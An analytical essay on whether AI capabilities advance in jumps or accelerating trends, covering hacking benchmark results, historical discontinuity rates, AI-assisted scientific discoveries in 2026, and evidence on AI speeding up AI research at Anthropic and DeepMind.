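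Anthropic didn't keep its lead for long, which also supports Hanson and Christiano. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated company attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and by June it was level with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, rivals can catch up without discovering a secret, because they are making the same general improvements.

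A larger change followed later in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The apparent size of the jump depends on the test. Success more than quadrupled on the easy challenges, doubled on the medium ones and stayed at zero on the elite ones. The difficulty labels are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

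### Jumps and faster trends

A jump and a faster trend can look alike at first, but a jump puts AI ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount of time, while a faster trend gives it a lead that keeps growing. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, which is roughly what METR originally found. One company then makes a discovery that immediately doubles that length but leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Another makes the length grow 40% faster, so that it doubles every five months.

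| Growth in task length after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 3.3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| One immediate doubling, then the old trend | 6.6 times | 22 times | 760 times |
| 40% faster growth | 5.3 times | 28 times | 4,100 times |

The jump looks more impressive than the faster trend for almost a year and a half, but after five years the faster trend has taken AI more than five times as far. A forecaster who knows the old trend but misses the jump stays seven months off, while the error of a forecaster who misses the faster trend grows every year.

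Forecasters therefore have good reason to worry about changes in the rate of AI progress, even if they are confident that there won't be a sudden jump. Epoch's results suggest that reasoning models brought both a jump and a change in rate. Grace found that in older technologies, too, changes in the rate of progress often came with a jump. Progress in superconductors, for instance, went from 0.41 kelvins a year to 5.7 around the time of the YBCO discovery.

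One result can't distinguish the two explanations. When Mythos Preview came out above the trend, AISI saw what it would have seen under either one. Only later models could show whether progress would continue at the new pace or return to the old one, and by then anyone who needed to prepare for faster progress would have lost several months.

### Applying the historical record

AI Impacts' search gives some idea of how often to expect large jumps, but the answer depends heavily on how we count. On average, the trends it studied had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If that rate applied to AI, the chance of at least one in the next decade would be

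1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large, robust discontinuities. If AI companies release 30 models that each add a data point, the chance of at least one becomes

1 − 0.986³⁰ ≈ 34%

Companies could easily release 30 such models within a decade, so the same historical record seems to support both 1% and 34%.

Neither rate fits AI well. The yearly rate is probably too low, because it includes long periods when hardly anyone was trying to build a taller tower or a faster ship, whereas AI companies are spending enormous sums every month. The rate per data point is probably too high, because it treats every new model like a new kind of ship. If a company split one improvement across ten small releases, its risk of a jump would appear ten times higher, even though the split made progress smoother.

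AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so both rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology. But each rate is for a single trend, and researchers follow dozens of AI benchmarks. With 50 independent trends and the lower rate, the chance of a large jump in at least one over a decade would be about 39%. Benchmarks aren't independent, since a better model tends to improve on many of them at once, but we should expect some to jump even if AI as a whole doesn't.

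A more serious problem is that years of past progress mean something very different in a field that moves this fast. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years contain about 17 doublings:

2^(120 ÷ 7) ≈ 145,000

AI Impacts would count a new model as even a moderate discontinuity only if it could handle tasks about 145,000 times as long as the old trend predicted. If the trend predicted one-hour tasks, the model would have to manage tasks that take a person around 70 years of full-time work. A large discontinuity, equal to 100 years of progress at the old rate, would require about 171 doublings of task length at once, which is not plausible.

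AI could therefore go overnight from writing a short program to running a company for a year without AI Impacts counting the jump as a discontinuity, though hardly anyone would call it gradual. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings of a one-hour task. At one doubling every seven months, the jump would put AI only about six and a half years ahead of the trend.

The historical record is better evidence about how technologies improve than about whether AI will surprise people. It gives Hanson and Christiano good reason to expect that one discovery will rarely match decades of ordinary progress, but not that jumps of a year or two will be rare, whether they come from one discovery or from many small improvements combined.

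### A better yardstick

It would be more useful to say that a jump matters if people get less warning of a particular AI ability than they need to prepare for it. The warning period starts when an AI first shows part of the ability and ends when it can do the whole thing reliably.

Suppose a group of hospitals needs nine months to replace some vulnerable software. If AI takes two years to go from occasionally breaking into such software to doing so reliably, the hospitals have enough time, even if AI becomes a thousand times better at it. If the change takes four months, they don't have enough time, even if AI becomes only three times better. Whether the hospitals can finish the work in time matters more than the size of the improvement.

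This measure requires people to decide in advance which abilities matter. OpenAI has done this for hacking. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. The company had placed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Astra did well enough in the company's early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out "Critical".

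A written threshold makes it harder to decide afterwards that an ability was never important. But "many" well-defended systems is vague, and OpenAI is judging its own product. AISI is independent and its ranges are more precise, although they lack the active defenders that attackers usually face.

No model completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network until Mythos Preview did, so there was no earlier warning to be had from counting completed attacks. An organisation that needed a year to improve its defences would have had to start well before then, perhaps when models first got halfway through one.

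People get more warning of abilities that spread slowly from the leading companies to everyone else. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. But the later tests covered progress only up to February 2026, so they can't show how long downloadable models will take to match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

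## If AI speeds up scientific research, will technology jump?

Faster research will probably not make technology as a whole jump. Most discoveries have to go through testing, manufacture and adoption, and AI has sped up these later stages much less than it has sped up discovery. AI research is the most likely exception, because developers can run its experiments in software and score them quickly. By late 2026, there was fairly good evidence that AI research had sped up at one leading company, and weaker evidence elsewhere.

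### From discovery to product

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when Byrnes used it as an example. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

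The proof has almost no immediate practical use, even in cryptography, which relies heavily on prime numbers. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was only certain to be right if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's work also proves the form that Miller needed, as Michael Rubinstein confirmed with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the test now has a guarantee. But engineers have long used a version that makes random checks, and after 40 of them a number that isn't prime has less than one chance in a trillion trillion of passing.

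Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can easily find the determinant of a very large grid. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Like Carnot's limit on heat engines, this result helps people avoid futile attempts, but it doesn't give them a new device.

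These results fit the patent data, in which mathematics was the scientific field furthest from inventions. Protein design is much closer to them. On 24 November OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design proteins to bind to chosen molecules, with some help from specialised models. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

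An 11% success rate is quite useful if tests are cheap. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a good chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

But binding is only an early step towards a medicine. A drug company still has to find out whether the protein binds only to its target, stays intact in the body, helps patients and is safe, and then work out how to make it in quantity. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved.

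### The case for delay

A September 2026 survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech suggests that the later stages of research are already holding it back. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average (Codreanu et al., *AI in Science*, 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

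Research can speed up even while its backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test eight. With AI it comes up with 40 and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by 30 a month instead of two, but it completes 25% more tests. If AI helps it choose the best ten of the 40, those tests will be more valuable too. The survey doesn't measure that benefit. Google also has an interest in the results because it sells AI.

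Benjamin Jones, who worked with Ahmadpoor on the distances between patents and papers, expects bottlenecks to limit the gains severely. As Jones (2026) argues in *AI in Research & Development*, a rocket with a thousand excellent parts and no engine doesn't fly, and research similarly depends on its weakest steps. He and Ahmadpoor found evidence that science and invention follow a harmonic average, in which the worst components matter most. For steps done one after another, this gives

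overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI makes half of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest alone, research goes only twice as fast.

Jones cites historical evidence that computing became around 10¹⁷ times more productive over five decades, while the productivity of the whole economy roughly tripled. He expects a similar pattern with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design a cancer drug, but most of the remaining steps are experiments, so he doesn't expect researchers to find such drugs ten times faster.

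The comparison with computers may not hold for AI, which can take over a growing range of tasks. Jones's formula also implies that if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, research will speed up slowly at first and then very abruptly as the last bottlenecks disappear. Making 90% of the work instantaneous speeds research up tenfold, and making 99% instantaneous speeds it up a hundredfold.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, argues that research accounts for only part of economic growth, and that an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could probably do most other jobs as well. Companies would then gain more from using it for ordinary work throughout the economy. This seems plausible for the next few years, because a company can benefit from a cheaper accountant immediately, while the benefits of public research have usually taken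 8 to 15 years to appear in productivity figures. The argument is less convincing over several decades, since Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated very high returns to public research.

AI could cut some of the usual delay between scientific research and new technology. Part of that delay came from training new scientists, and copying an AI model takes far less time than educating a doctoral student. But AI can't make a factory's concrete set much faster or persuade a cautious hospital to change its equipment.

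### Can AI run the trials too?

Those who expect faster change reply that AI will also take over the testing. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 materials in 17 days and succeeded with 41. Other chemists soon disputed whether any of the 41 was new, partly because they thought the laboratory's software had misinterpreted its X-ray measurements. The robots sped up the mixing and heating, but people still had to check the resulting materials.

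AI may also reduce the number of tests that scientists need. If better predictions raised the share of drug candidates that succeed in human trials from 10% to 20%, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would still take as long to test. A study of whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of new medicines without making the first of them arrive much sooner.

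Testing machines and materials doesn't require waiting for patients to age, so they could improve much faster if robots did both the testing and the manufacturing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. But it says hardly anyone has worked out how long even such an AI would need to build a particular technology. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and estimate how long building it would take.

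The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. That would be an extraordinary jump, but nobody has abundant robot labour yet.

Calculations like this can at least show what is possible. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuel rocket could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Nobody could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict when a government would pay for the rocket, either, and the same is true of Binder's solar panels.

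### AI research as the likely exception

AI research suits trial and error better than most fields do. A developer can change a few lines of code, train a small model and test it within hours, without lab experiments or regulatory approval. The largest training runs are slow and expensive, but an AI system can do much of the work that leads up to them.

The companies' evidence that this has begun is hard to interpret. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not identify accurately who led a project. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps people with much of the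 other 74%.

Anthropic staff report far larger gains. Those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Such self-reported estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

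Anthropic's contributors also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, so the real gain is smaller if AI writes more verbose code.

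Benchmark scores are better evidence, because they measure the models that the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the basis for the estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The assessors had access to scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

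A doubling is consistent with much larger gains for individual workers. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, Jones's formula would give an overall speed-up of about two. The unchanged part might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. The staff may also be exaggerating.

The doubling depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, so some of Anthropic's progress may have been catching up with rivals. Most of the tests also use tasks with clear right answers, where AI has improved most.

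METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This weakens the most obvious alternative explanation, though companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of this.

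Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying they protected commercial secrets and avoided showing other companies how to go faster. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much. He also pointed out that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

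### A threshold and a disagreement

Anthropic had defined a dramatic acceleration in advance. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. The threshold matters because Anthropic had planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it was reached.

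People still disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed it, which Anthropic had denied. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, but based this on expected future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

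The threshold was still useful because it made the argument about a factor of two rather than about whether AI was "taking off". But the acceleration had been under way for about a year by the time outsiders could examine the evidence.

Google DeepMind's evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes that people handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The rest still needed human work, and people still chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed training problems.

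DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests rose about 30% faster after April 2026 than before, at 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result can't rule out a moderate acceleration. A 30% speedup is also at the bottom of METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, so the two companies' figures are closer than their conclusions suggest.

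Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, was more enthusiastic than Google's safety report. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He spoke over a month after the report, so things may have changed. He was also promoting the company's models, whereas the report was meant to assess whether they were dangerous. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that AI had sped up research more at Anthropic than at DeepMind, and neither company could measure the effect precisely.

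### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Doubling the speed of research once is different from starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more researchers or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which leads to better algorithms. Whether this loop can sustain the acceleration depends on how much of each gain carries through to the next round.

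They estimate that algorithms and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. Because improvements get harder to find, research effort apparently has to grow as fast as algorithms do just to keep progress steady. They also estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each extra point raises research effort by about 15%, then

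0.065 × 15% ≈ 1%

and a 1% improvement in algorithms pays for the next one. Above 15% a point, progress would keep speeding up by itself.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the second model would have had to make research 15% more productive than the first to sustain the acceleration. The paper's rough estimate is 9%. Anthropic's engineers had said that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms increases research effort by only 0.6%, and the acceleration fades unless the company adds people or chips.

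Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below the 15% threshold. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the later doubling from about six times to 12 times was real, and the models gained fewer than about four and a half points in the meantime, the gain per point would exceed 15%. Self-reports are much too unreliable to show that this has happened, but the acceleration could become self-sustaining without anyone outside the company knowing.

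One reason to expect it to fade is an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain and ran out of ideas much more slowly. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, even a superintelligent programmer can only double the program's speed.

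### Better algorithms without more compute

Compute could be a more serious limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and Cunningham and colleagues use two simple equations to explain why that matters. The usual assumption is that

capability = algorithms × compute

so algorithms that are ten times better are worth as much as ten times the compute. An extreme alternative is that

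capability = (algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

Under the second equation, a company can't benefit from better algorithms until it has enough compute to use them. Suppose it starts with 100 units of each.

| | Algorithms | Compute | Capability, first equation | Capability, second equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI makes the algorithms ten times better | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
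| The company then doubles its compute | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| It reaches ten times its original compute | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the second equation is right, AI could make a series of major algorithmic discoveries that have no visible effect until the company gets more compute. While the company has better algorithms than it can use, every doubling of compute quadruples capability instead of doubling it. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate capability would grow about 11-fold a year. A shortage of compute could therefore hide algorithmic progress that later produces what looks like a jump in capability, although people could foresee much of it by watching how quickly companies build data centres.

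The real relationship probably lies between the two equations. Gundlach extrapolated the figures for the largest models from much smaller experiments. Companies also kept buying larger computers, which may be why researchers found algorithms that suit them. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for different algorithms and find some that work well at small scale. University laboratories, which can't afford the largest machines, already do this to some extent.

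Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not spread to the rest of technology. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to score. But if an AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, the acceleration could quickly spread to everything else.
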